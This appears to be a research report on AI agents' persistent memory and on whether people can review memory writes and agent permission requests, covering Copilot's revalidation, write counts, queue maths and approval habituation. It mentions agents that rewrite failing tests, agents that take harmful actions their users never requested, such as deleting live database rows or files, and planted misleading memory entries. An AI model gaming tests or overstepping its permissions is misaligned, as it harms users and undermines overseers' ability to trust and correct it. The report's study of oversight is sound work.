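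Agents also use few of the memory entries they are given. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) tracked entries that several memory systems had placed in an agent's context. The agent acted on an average of 0.4% to 4.1% of them, depending on the system. Most of the entries placed in context were irrelevant to the task, but the agent also left more than half of the relevant ones unused. Of the 714 entries it did act on, 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 made no difference. The researchers could not determine the effect of the other 213, so the harmful share could be anywhere from 2% to 32%.

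Agents may never see many of the entries they save. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes agents that played 25 games and stored 3,262 memories. The software retrieved only 632 of these (19%) automatically, though the agents could find others by searching. At 10 seconds each, a person would need about 2 hours 47 minutes to approve 1,000 entries. If the agent only ever saw 19% of them, the person would have spent about 2 hours 15 minutes of that time on entries it never saw.

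Checking later saves this time only if software does the checks. If a person had to confirm an entry every time the agent used it, again at 10 seconds each, checking later would take longer than approval once the agent used each retrieved entry more than about five times.

Some entries are also used much more often than the average. In *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), the most-used 10% of memories accounted for 21% to 62% of the times the software supplied a memory to an agent. A harmful entry in that group would do far more damage than a typical harmful entry. And with a small memory like that of Hermes, which loads every entry into every session, the agent sees every entry each time.

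An unused entry can still be harmful. Garimella found a database username and password stored word for word, and 703 memories with identifying details about people other than the user. Anyone who gained access to the store could read these entries, whether or not ChatGPT ever used them.

### Entries that were right when approved

An approved entry can become wrong when the code changes. *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (2026) gives the example of an entry that names the function handling logins as `authenticate_user`. A reviewer could correctly approve it, and a developer could rename the function to `login` that same afternoon. If the agent then stores the new name, a search for similar text returns both entries with nothing to show which is current.

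Outdated entries can be worse than having no memory. Bronsdon (2026), in *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, reports a test in which the facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) recommends that agents treat a retrieved entry as a hypothesis until they check it against the live environment.

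### How Copilot checks a memory

GitHub built Copilot's memory around this kind of check. Its engineering post *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* gives the example of an agent that reviews a code change and notices the same version number in three files. The agent stores the fact that the three numbers must match, the file and line where each appears, and a reason for remembering the fact.

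When a later session starts, the software puts the repository's most recent memories into the prompt, with an instruction to open the cited lines before applying a memory. If the lines contradict the memory or no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lines support the memory and it is useful, the agent stores it again, which renews its date.

GitHub considered a background service that would merge duplicates, resolve conflicts and remove stale entries. It decided against this because of the engineering work and the cost of running the models, and because the agent would still have to reconcile memories with the code when it used them. A fact that is true on one branch (a separate line of work on the code) may be false on another. In GitHub's tests, checking a few lines when using a memory added no significant delay.

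GitHub's current documentation still includes the check but describes expiry differently. In March 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* that memories expire after 28 days, but it now applies that limit only to unused memories. This may make little practical difference, since storing a memory again already renewed its date under the original design.

In Copilot's command-line version, a user can answer the permission prompt for a memory write with "don't ask again in this repo", according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. Checking saved memories later then becomes the main safeguard.

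The agent carries out that check because its prompt tells it to, so an agent that neglects the instruction relies on an unchecked memory. In Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* (2026), the surrounding system handles revalidation instead of leaving it to the model. Any limit on the number of checks also creates a risk that the agent will miss a correction. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) sets up a case in which looking up a memory's source always reveals a later correction, but the agent can make only a limited number of lookups and misses the correction if it uses them all on other memories.

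### What GitHub tested

GitHub worried most about outdated, false or planted memories, so it seeded test repositories with memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. In every test case, the agents found the contradiction and stored a correction.

GitHub doesn't say how many cases there were or which models it used. These entries were among the easiest to detect, because opening the citation was enough. An attacker could cite a real line that appears to support a misleading entry, and GitHub doesn't report testing for this.

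The company also compared Copilot with and without memory in everyday use. Developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes into the codebase when it had memory, compared with 83% when it didn't. Feedback on Copilot's code reviews was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. Both differences were very unlikely to be due to chance.

The merge rate measures usefulness, not safety, and a harmful memory could raise it. An agent that had learned to rewrite failing tests, like the agents in the experiments by Liang and colleagues, might produce changes that look finished and that developers accept sooner.

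### Entries with no code behind them

Copilot's check works well for facts about code because the code determines whether they are true, and the agent can read it quickly. The citation still has to be precise. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes a memory for claims that a coding agent has already verified. Most claims would have been marked as doubtful if any change to the relevant file were enough, so the system ties each claim to the exact content that supported it. It also allows for claims that the agent can't settle with the evidence available to it.

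Preferences, permissions and goals often can't be checked against the code. Copilot has stored personal preferences, including ones it infers, since May 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Pro, Pro+ users*. The citations for these preferences may include the user's own words. Copilot checks a repository-level fact against the code, but for a preference it uses what GitHub calls its "best judgment".

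If Copilot had stored the staging note as a preference, it might have cited the developer's message about skipping the slow tests. The citation would be valid because the message is genuine, but it proves only that the developer once gave permission, not that the permission covers other releases. If Copilot had stored the note as a repository-level fact, it might have cited the line in the release script that starts the tests, which would also still be there. Expiry would not have helped either, because the colleague's checkout release came after three weeks, within the four-week limit.

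A team can write down its rules so the agent can check its memories against them. OpenAI advises Codex users to keep required guidance in `AGENTS.md`, an instruction file stored with the code, or in other project documents, rather than in memories alone. If `AGENTS.md` required the staging tests before every release, the agent could find that the note contradicts it.

Even without a written rule, the agent can ask before an irreversible action, as Liang and colleagues suggest. The question would then reach someone who knows that the release affects payments. This brings back requests for approval, but only when an irreversible action depends on a saved entry, and it relies on the agent to recognise when that is the case.

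### Notices, deletion and rollback

Someone has to notice and remove whatever these checks miss. Save notices help at the start by showing what the agent stored, but they don't show when it later uses the entry. ChatGPT can now list sources below a response, such as a saved memory or a past chat, so a user who gets an odd answer can check them for a possible cause. OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the response.

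Copilot users can delete their own preferences on a settings page, but only repository owners can open the page of shared facts, according to GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for your personal account*. A shared note could therefore cause problems for the colleague with the checkout release even if that colleague can't open the page. Users can also ask Copilot to forget something. GitHub says Copilot then directs them to the right page and, where voting is available, votes the memory down.

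Deletion often removes less than users expect. To remove a fact from ChatGPT, a user has to delete the saved memory, the chat it came from, and any file or connected app that contains it. Choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the source in place. *What should AI forget?* (2026) notes that people often misunderstand what deleting data accomplishes.

Some plans for ChatGPT include a version history of saved memories. For Microsoft's Copilot Memory, which is separate from GitHub's, *Microsoft Purview Retention Policies for Copilot Memory* (Asböck, 2026) describes policies that keep earlier versions of edited or deleted items for a set period. Old versions help an investigator work out what an agent knew when it acted. Restoring a whole store to an earlier date discards every good entry added since, along with the bad ones.

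All of these tools depend on people opening them, and there is little evidence about whether they do. OpenAI and GitHub give no usage figures in their guides. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. One had switched the feature on and "never opened the management interface", and some didn't know such tools existed. Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *AI Never Forgets*, interviewed 20 ChatGPT users, most of whom were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them, which suggests they had not been checking. Neither study can be used to estimate how many people check, and developers might look after a coding agent's notes more carefully.

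Several participants in the Chinese study wanted to decide what enters memory, and the researchers propose a "pending" state similar to a staged write. They also caution that more control requires more mental effort. Someone who never opens the memory page might not read approval prompts carefully either.

### Actions that deletion can't reverse

Even a user who does find a bad entry may find it late. Suppose an entry would affect n sessions, someone who notices it does so after d of them, and p is the chance that anyone notices at all. If each session suffers the same harm, later deletion prevents more of it than approval with catch rate c when

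p × (1 − d/n) > c

If a bad entry would affect 50 sessions and someone always notices it after five, deleting it then prevents 90% of the harm. A reviewer who catches half of the bad entries before they are saved prevents only 50%. But if people later notice only half of the bad entries, deletion prevents 45% of the harm, slightly less than the reviewer does.

Deleting an entry also leaves behind whatever the agent has since derived from it, like the skills in the study that Lin and colleagues describe. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) argues that deletion must remain meaningful even after a memory has become part of a skill. Traces can also remain inside a model. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed individual exchanges from a model's internal record of a conversation, but an attack could still distinguish the edited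 record from one that had never contained the exchange.

The formula is least reliable for entries like the staging note, because the harm may come all at once. If the first untested checkout release charges customers twice, deleting the note the next morning doesn't reverse the charges. A check after the first use would also come too late for a remembered permission to send money, erase data or disclose a secret.

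## How many writes there are and how many a person can review

Whether a person can check every memory write before an agent acts on it depends on how many writes there are. Researchers have counted memory writes for ChatGPT users, but few counts exist for coding agents, and there seems to be no published count for teams of agents.

### What ChatGPT saved

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined ChatGPT histories that 80 people had requested from OpenAI under EU data protection law. Sixty-five of these people had memory entries, about 32 each and 2,050 in total. Only 84 entries followed a message with a word such as "remember" or "save". ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request that the researchers could detect.

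*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes the group of 300 donors that the 80 people came from. Each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to take part. Even if the 65 people had collected all their entries within 90 days, they would have averaged only about one entry per person every three days. Some histories went back much further, so the true rate was probably lower. But the entries came in clusters. A conversation in which ChatGPT saved anything produced about two entries on average, so a person who had to approve each entry would have had nothing to review for days and then two entries in one conversation.

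Zaman and Hoque studied conversation histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026 (*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, 2026). They counted 7,051 memory updates from 766 users, about nine each, and 4.64% of the updates followed a user's command. Everyone in the study taken together averaged about one update for every 25 conversations. Each history starts with the person's first conversation, but the paper doesn't report when each person began using memory, so nobody can calculate a daily rate from its figures.

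Garimella's 12,112 memories also came from 766 donors, probably the same people, for an average of about 16 each. Zaman and Hoque grouped entries by conversation, which may explain their lower count. Like Dash and colleagues, they identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", so both studies would have missed a request like "from now on, call me Sam". Even so, all these counts suggest that ChatGPT saved most entries without being asked, and that an average user would have had at most a few dozen to review.

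The counts come from an older version of ChatGPT's memory. Since September 2026, ChatGPT has by default shown users a summary instead of a list of entries, and Zaman and Hoque believe that the data users can download no longer includes the entries, so outsiders may be unable to repeat the count. They would also have no clear unit to count, since a single background update to the summary could change a dozen facts.

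### What coding agents save

Some coding agents hardly write to memory. In five runs reported in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), agents made at most one voluntary memory write per run, although their instructions mentioned memory 32 times. In another run, the agent never used its memory tools in 114 turns, even though the store already held four notes relevant to the task.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) gives a higher count from a single software project on which Claude Code had worked for eight months. At the end of each session, software searches the transcript for decisions and "dead-ends" (approaches tried and abandoned). The software had proposed 340 of these entries, and 106 remained after review. Helwig recorded 90 session boundaries in the last two months, so proposals averaged at most 3.8 per session in that period.

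The project also built up 389 memory files, and Helwig doesn't say how many writes went into them. The agent usually sorts the proposals before Helwig reviews them in batches. Helwig didn't measure how long this takes.

Memory stores can also grow large without anyone noticing. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents. One opened Codex's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many about details of past runs. None of the 12 had maintained their agent's memory continuously.

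Agents that share a memory may write more than they would separately. Nous Research warns users not to let two Hermes agents share the same memory, because each would build on the other's entries until the memory held things that neither agent nor the user had written. The company doesn't say how many extra writes this would cause.

### How long agents run, and how many at once

Better figures exist on how much people use agents, although none of these studies reports memory writes per hour. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured Codex use in the week before 11 June 2026. About 67% of users on business accounts and 64% on personal accounts never had two agents running at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only 11% kept to one agent at a time, and 29% ran five or more at some point in the week. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours a day,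 and the total at the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible only with several agents running at once.

Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) gives a different figure from OpenAI, that more than 60% of users run several tasks at once at some point in the day. The figures may differ partly because Johnston and colleagues counted only separate conversations that overlapped for more than 30 seconds.

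In early 2026, Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, and only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026). Auto mode and its classifier have since become the default. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default.

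Vorwerck also interviewed some heavy users. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. Martin Emde of the software company Gusto started 2,425 sessions between December and early August, or about ten a day.

Zhou says only auto mode makes the overnight runs possible. If an agent had to stop for approval of each memory write, it would wait through the night. Staged writes let the agent keep working, but someone still has to review them all in the morning.

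### What raises or lowers the count

A storage cap limits how much an agent can keep, but not how often it writes. Hermes's two memory files together hold up to about 25 entries. When a file is full, the software rejects new entries until the agent shortens or deletes old ones. Each new entry then usually comes with at least one edit or deletion, so the reviewer has two or more writes to judge instead of one.

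Removing duplicates helps a little. Hermes rejects an entry that exactly matches an existing one, but it would allow both "user prefers terse replies" and "user likes short answers".

Rules about what to save probably make more difference. Claude Code skips anything it could work out from the code or that the project's instruction file already covers, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Hermes is supposed to skip temporary file paths and facts that are easy to look up. But it saves completed work, such as a database migration, so a busy agent always has something to record. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found that two deliberately keep nothing between sessions.

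Background processes can add memory writes without any user input. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) describes Claude-Mem, an add-on for Claude Code that logs when the agent reads code, edits it or runs tests. A background process condenses this log into stored observations. The number of writes then depends on how much the agent does, so a long overnight run could produce many.

Rewriting old entries can produce a large batch at once. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked the instruction files that coding agents read in 1,867 software projects. Like agent memory, these files consist of short standing notes. Apart from occasional mass rewrites, they gained an average of 4.7 instructions each time someone saved a new version. Rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file accounted for two-thirds of all the instructions that disappeared.

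The median file held 39 instructions. If an agent rewrote a memory of that size in the same way, the reviewer would have to judge about 30 deletions at once. Chakrabarti argues that people rarely delete single instructions because they no longer know why someone added them. The reviewer would have the same difficulty with each of these deletions.

### A day with 400 writes

If a developer runs 10 agents, and each works through 8 sessions a day with 5 memory writes per session, the agents make 400 writes a day. All three numbers are assumptions, and 10 agents is very heavy use. If each agent worked for seven hours, they would run for 70 hours in total, about as long as the agents of an OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile. Five writes per session is slightly more than the highest estimate from Helwig's project.

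In Yan's experiment, the people who approved every agent action took about 8 seconds per action. There is no comparable figure for memory writes, but at that speed the developer would need about 53 minutes to review all 400. If also opening each entry's source raised the time to 30 seconds per entry, the review would take 3 hours 20 minutes.

| Assumed day | Writes | Review at 8 seconds each | Review at 30 seconds each |
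|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant, 4 sessions, 5 writes per session | 20 | 2 min 40 s | 10 min |
| 10 sessions in total, as for Emde, 5 writes per session | 50 | 6 min 40 s | 25 min |
| 10 agents, 8 sessions each, 1 write per session | 80 | 10 min 40 s | 40 min |
| 10 agents, 8 sessions each, 5 writes per session | 400 | 53 min 20 s | 3 h 20 min |

Even at the faster speed, reviewing 400 writes a day for five days would take about four and a half hours. By comparison, Anthropic says Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool.

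The faster speed may also be too fast. If 2% of the 400 writes were harmful, a reviewer with the same 60% catch rate as those participants would stop about five of the eight, which works out to roughly 11 minutes of review per harmful write stopped. That time would be well spent if one of the five would have led to an untested checkout release, but not if all five were about formatting.

The total also leaves out the effect of interruptions. If 400 prompts were spread over an eight-hour day, one would arrive every 72 seconds on average. Few people could concentrate on other work, even though the decisions themselves would take less than an hour in all.

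### When writes arrive faster than reviews

Staging the writes removes the constant prompts, but the developer still has to keep up with the queue. Suppose W writes arrive each day and the developer spends T seconds a day on review, at t seconds per write. If W is larger than T/t, the backlog after D days is

B = D × (W − T/t)

With half an hour a day and 8 seconds per write, the developer can review 225 of the 400. The backlog grows by 175 a day and reaches 875 after five working days. If the developer reviews the oldest writes first, a write added then will wait almost four working days. At 30 seconds per write, the developer reviews only 60 a day, the backlog reaches 1,700, and the wait is about 28 working days.

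While their notes wait for review, the agents work without them. They may repeat a mistake that a waiting note would have prevented, or learn the same fact again and propose it in different words, which makes the queue longer. Staged edits in Hermes can also go out of date, and the user then has to reject them and ask for new ones.

The developer could also clear the queue by approving every waiting write at once. If 2% of a backlog of 875 were harmful, all 17 or 18 harmful writes would enter memory. Rejecting everything would be safer but would discard more than 850 sound writes.

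A queue can form even when the developer has enough time on average. An agent that runs overnight leaves all its writes for the morning, and a mass rewrite can add dozens at once. The developer therefore needs spare time to catch up after these bursts. All these calculations also assume that people judge the last entry in a long queue as carefully as the first.

### One person with one assistant

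Reviewing every memory looks much more practical for someone who uses a single assistant. Users in the first ChatGPT study had an average of 32 memories, which would have taken each user about four minutes to review at 8 seconds per memory, probably spread over months.

Zhang and colleagues tested a more demanding case with MemoSync, a system that stores nothing in an agent's long-term memory until the developer approves it. They had 132 people build two small web applications with a coding agent over four sessions totaling a little over two hours. A third used MemoSync, a third used an agent that saved memories automatically, and the rest shared a plain text file with the agent.

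MemoSync users approved proposals, edited them or otherwise controlled the memory an average of 25 times, or about six times per session. People in the other two groups averaged fewer than one such action in the whole study. MemoSync users also inspected the memory about 70 times, compared with seven to nine times in the other groups. The researchers still detected no difference in how much work people felt they were doing or how long the tasks took.

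MemoSync users also built better applications, earning 60% of the available points, compared with 48% for those with automatic memory and 51% for those with the text file. Approval may not be the reason, because MemoSync also let people choose which memories the agent used for each request and check afterwards whether it had followed them. The experiment shows that frequent review can fit into a short period of work with one agent, but it does not show that the review was effective, because the researchers did not measure how many harmful entries people caught.

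People's views on confirmation may also depend on how often they have to do it. All 12 developers in the interviews wanted agents to ask before writing to memory. When nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, several wanted fewer repeated confirmations. One had told the agent to write variable names in camelCase, and thought it should have saved that preference without asking.

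## How judgment changes when people approve repeatedly

Calculations of how many memory writes a person can review assume that the person keeps reading them. No published study seems to have measured whether people catch fewer harmful memory entries as the requests repeat, so most of the evidence comes from studies of people repeatedly approving agents' commands, code changes, phone permissions and browser warnings.

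### Four reasons a reviewer catches less

*Habituation* is the weakening of a person's response to a prompt as it repeats. The hundredth memory prompt has the same box and buttons as the first, and the reviewer may click before taking in the words. This can happen even when the reviewer is well rested, and a prompt that looks different may bring their attention back for a while. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

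*Fatigue* comes from effort. Someone who compares 60 notes with the conversations they came from gets tired, and a break will probably help more than a redesigned prompt. One practitioner who read each request before answering it called this "exhausting".

*Learned trust* is a change of opinion. A reviewer who has seen many good requests expects the next one to be good too, which can be reasonable. Suppose the reviewer starts with no idea how often the agent goes wrong and then sees n sound requests in a row. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for this situation, the chance that the next request is harmful is

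1 / (n + 2)

A reviewer who has seen only sound requests might estimate the chance that the next one is harmful as 1/(n + 2), where n is the number seen so far. After 50 sound requests, that chance is about 2%. If reading a request takes 10 seconds and catching a harmful one saves an hour, reading is worthwhile only while the chance is above one in 360. The reviewer could therefore sensibly stop reading after 358 sound requests.

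The reviewer may count a request as sound only because nothing bad has happened yet. A harmful command often does its damage immediately, but the staging note had no effect for three weeks, and during that time the developer would have counted it as another good entry. A long run of good notes about formatting is also weak evidence that a note on permissions is sound.

Even a fresh and attentive reviewer can easily miss rare targets. In laboratory search tasks, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People learn to expect nothing and may give up the search sooner. If one memory write in 50 is harmful, a careful reviewer will nearly always find nothing wrong.

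Learned trust and rarity can lower the catch rate even if the reviewer remains just as good at telling harmful requests from sound ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, assumes that each request seems more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who rejects those above some cut-off. The reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds apart is

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

The ability to tell overreach from sound requests is measured by d′ = z(c) − z(f), where c is the catch rate, f is the share of sound requests wrongly rejected, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. In Yan's experiment, the people asked about every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and 5.9% of the actions their task required, which makes d′ about 1.8. If their ability had stayed the same but they had become more reluctant to refuse, blocking only 1% of the required actions, then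 under this model they would have blocked about 30% of the overreach, half their actual catch rate.

### Phone permissions and browser warnings

App permissions raised similar problems long before AI agents existed. In 2012, Android phones listed the permissions an app wanted just before installing it, and users could only accept them all or cancel. *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others. About 17% of each group looked at the permissions. Of the 24 observed users whose attention the researchers classified, four looked at the list, ten knew about it but didn't look, and ten were unaware of it. Three of the ten who knew about it but didn't look said they had stopped reading it. About 90% of apps showed these warnings, so users had many chances to get used to them.

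Many users would have gained little from reading the list anyway. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant. Even so, a fifth of the observed users could describe canceling an installation because of an app's permissions.

Browser warnings worked better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied about 25 million warnings in everyday browsing, using data from consenting Firefox and Chrome users. The warnings filled the page and advised against continuing, but users could click through them.

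| Warning | Share clicked through in Firefox | Share clicked through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Problem with the site's security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, and users heeded most of them. Certificate warnings can mean an attacker is intercepting the connection, but they often come from a harmless mistake by the site's owner. Memory prompts are more like certificate warnings, because most of them are probably about entries that are fine to save.

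Chrome also repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a site. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the repeats may have made Chrome users pay less attention. They add that the repeats could also distort the click-through rates. If a user left one site after a warning but visited another nine times despite its warning, Firefox would record a rate of 50% and Chrome 90%, although the user made the same choices in both browsers.

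Surprise may also have mattered. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings about an untrusted certificate issuer but only 57% of those about an expired certificate. An untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, whereas an expired certificate often belongs to a site that used to work normally.

Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, and the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Designers of memory prompts can't simply copy this, because the right answer to most of their prompts is to approve.

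Another approach is to change how a warning looks each time. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) cites a brain-imaging study by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, who found that such "polymorphic" warnings reduce habituation in the brain. A changing prompt might get the developer to read the staging note more carefully, but it wouldn't help them see that the note is too broad.

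Doctors have a similar problem with prescribing software, which interrupts them with alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They override many of these alerts, often for good reasons, such as already knowing about the risk. The number of overrides therefore doesn't measure how many dangerous prescriptions doctors let through.

### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of how well people judge whether to approve an agent's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

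Testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The people added very little to the classifier. They rejected only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so using both checks on every command would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

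Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's catch rate stayed about the same.

Anthropic ran this test on its own product and used the result to justify making automated review the default. The testers also had little to lose, because they weren't working on their own projects. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings in which more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, some because they felt safe there and others because they wanted to finish the task. But Anthropic's testers may have taken more care because they knew about the evaluation.

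Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each group or explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt. The fall is in the direction that Turan's model assumes, but it doesn't measure a decline in any one person.

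Repetition within the session also can't explain why testers missed 83% of the dangerous commands early on. They may have been used to clicking through prompts before the study, or may not have understood what the commands would do.

Yan's participants had a much easier task because they read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and often had reason to refuse. They were also much better at refusing actions that looked intrusive than ones that looked helpful. Among those asked to approve every action, 79% refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling. Only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for the call.

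The classifier can also miss actions that look reasonable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action. Sometimes the user had approved something similar earlier. The staging note involves the same mistake.

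### What a 97% approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in real use. Anthropic's earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to show it.

With b for the share of commands that are dangerous and c for the catch rate, rejected dangerous commands make up b × c of all requests. Users reject only 3% of requests altogether, so

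c ≤ 3% / b

If 10% of commands were dangerous, users could be catching at most 30% of them. If 1% were dangerous, they could be catching anywhere from none to all of them. Anthropic says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so even very careful users would approve nearly everything. Users also reject Claude's plans much more often than its permission requests, so they don't approve everything it shows them.

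The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have become less careful or Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands.

Anthropic used a model to grade real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The figure was 2.4% for sessions with automated review. But users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

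### Reviewers who approve more over time

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Their comments on the code fell from about 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth.

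Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have approved more changes but kept inspecting them just as closely. This inference is weak because reviewers mostly comment when they see something to fix. Better code would receive fewer comments even if reviewers still read every line.

The researchers did not measure code quality, and they acknowledge that approving more would be rational if the agents had improved. Approval of human-written changes to the same codebases fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general, but the agents may still have improved. Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved only 42% of agents' changes, so they were far from approving automatically.

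An experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of learned trust. The researchers gave 36 programmers six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and in two it made an error that failed an automatic check. In the other two, its code passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case.

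Programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the difference remained after adjustment for task difficulty. The programmers may have relaxed once the agent got something right. Habituation and fatigue don't explain the result well, because one extra task adds little repetition or effort.

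Their catch rate also rose, from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Between the two rounds, the researchers showed every participant how their first solutions had done, so the study can't separate the effect of this feedback from that of practice. People who approve memory entries rarely learn which ones they got wrong, though a system could plant test entries and show them their mistakes.

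### When people turn the prompts off

Some users respond to repeated prompts by getting rid of them. Anthropic reports that 62% of those who use Claude Code on the command line have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This isn't always careless, since a developer may be running the agent in an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

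*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyses 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents that had deleted, damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could lead to this. It attributes 105 of them partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to judge the request (a few involved both). For example, one prompt asked for permission to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code inside that file.

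Neither category describes a user who carelessly approved a clear prompt. Such approvals may rarely cause harm, or people may rarely admit to them in public. The reports also can't show how often users catch harmful actions, because someone who stops an agent from deleting a file has little to report.

Salerno and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey of 107 practitioners about permissions. About a third said they had become less careful over time, and about a fifth approved requests by default. But 77% said they checked more carefully when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain extra privileges. These answers are self-reported, so the true share who have become less careful may be higher.

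The survey suggests that many people save their attention for requests that look risky. This would help them catch an entry such as "delete old backups without asking", but would help less with "staging tests may be skipped when they are slow", which sounds like an ordinary working habit.

Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline, not a lasting preference. An agent with persistent memory could easily mistake one for the other. If a tired developer approves ten package installations in a row, the agent might try to store "user is happy for packages to be installed without review" and ask the same tired developer to approve that entry.

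### What carries over to memory entries

Memory entries are usually easier to understand than commands. A tester may not know what a long shell command will do, but anyone on a software team can understand the staging note. People may therefore catch plainly false or unwanted entries at a rate closer to Yan's 60% than to Anthropic's 13.6%.

Readability helps reviewers less when an entry looks useful. The staging note looks useful, so it is more like the call to the airport, which most of Yan's participants approved.

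Habituation probably carries over to memory prompts, because they look alike and many entries are about similar things. People may also see some prompts as pointless. Some MemoSync users wanted fewer confirmations, and Zhang and colleagues quote one who thought the system should not wait for approval before correcting errors it found. Users who feel this way may click through those prompts and then miss a bad entry that looks similar.

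Learned trust could be a bigger problem for memory than for commands, because the damage from a bad entry may take weeks to appear. Fatigue should matter little for someone reviewing five entries a day, but it could matter a great deal for someone reviewing 400.

The effect of rarity depends on what share of the proposed entries are bad, which may vary widely. In the project that Qi and colleagues studied, almost half of the proposed entries were unfit to store, so a reviewer would have good reason to keep reading. An agent that proposed fewer bad entries would be safer overall, but its reviewer might catch a smaller share of them.

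### An experiment with memory entries

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) calls for controlled experiments that vary when an agent asks for approval and what the request shows. Researchers would measure how much the requests interrupt people, how well people understand them, and how many errors people catch.

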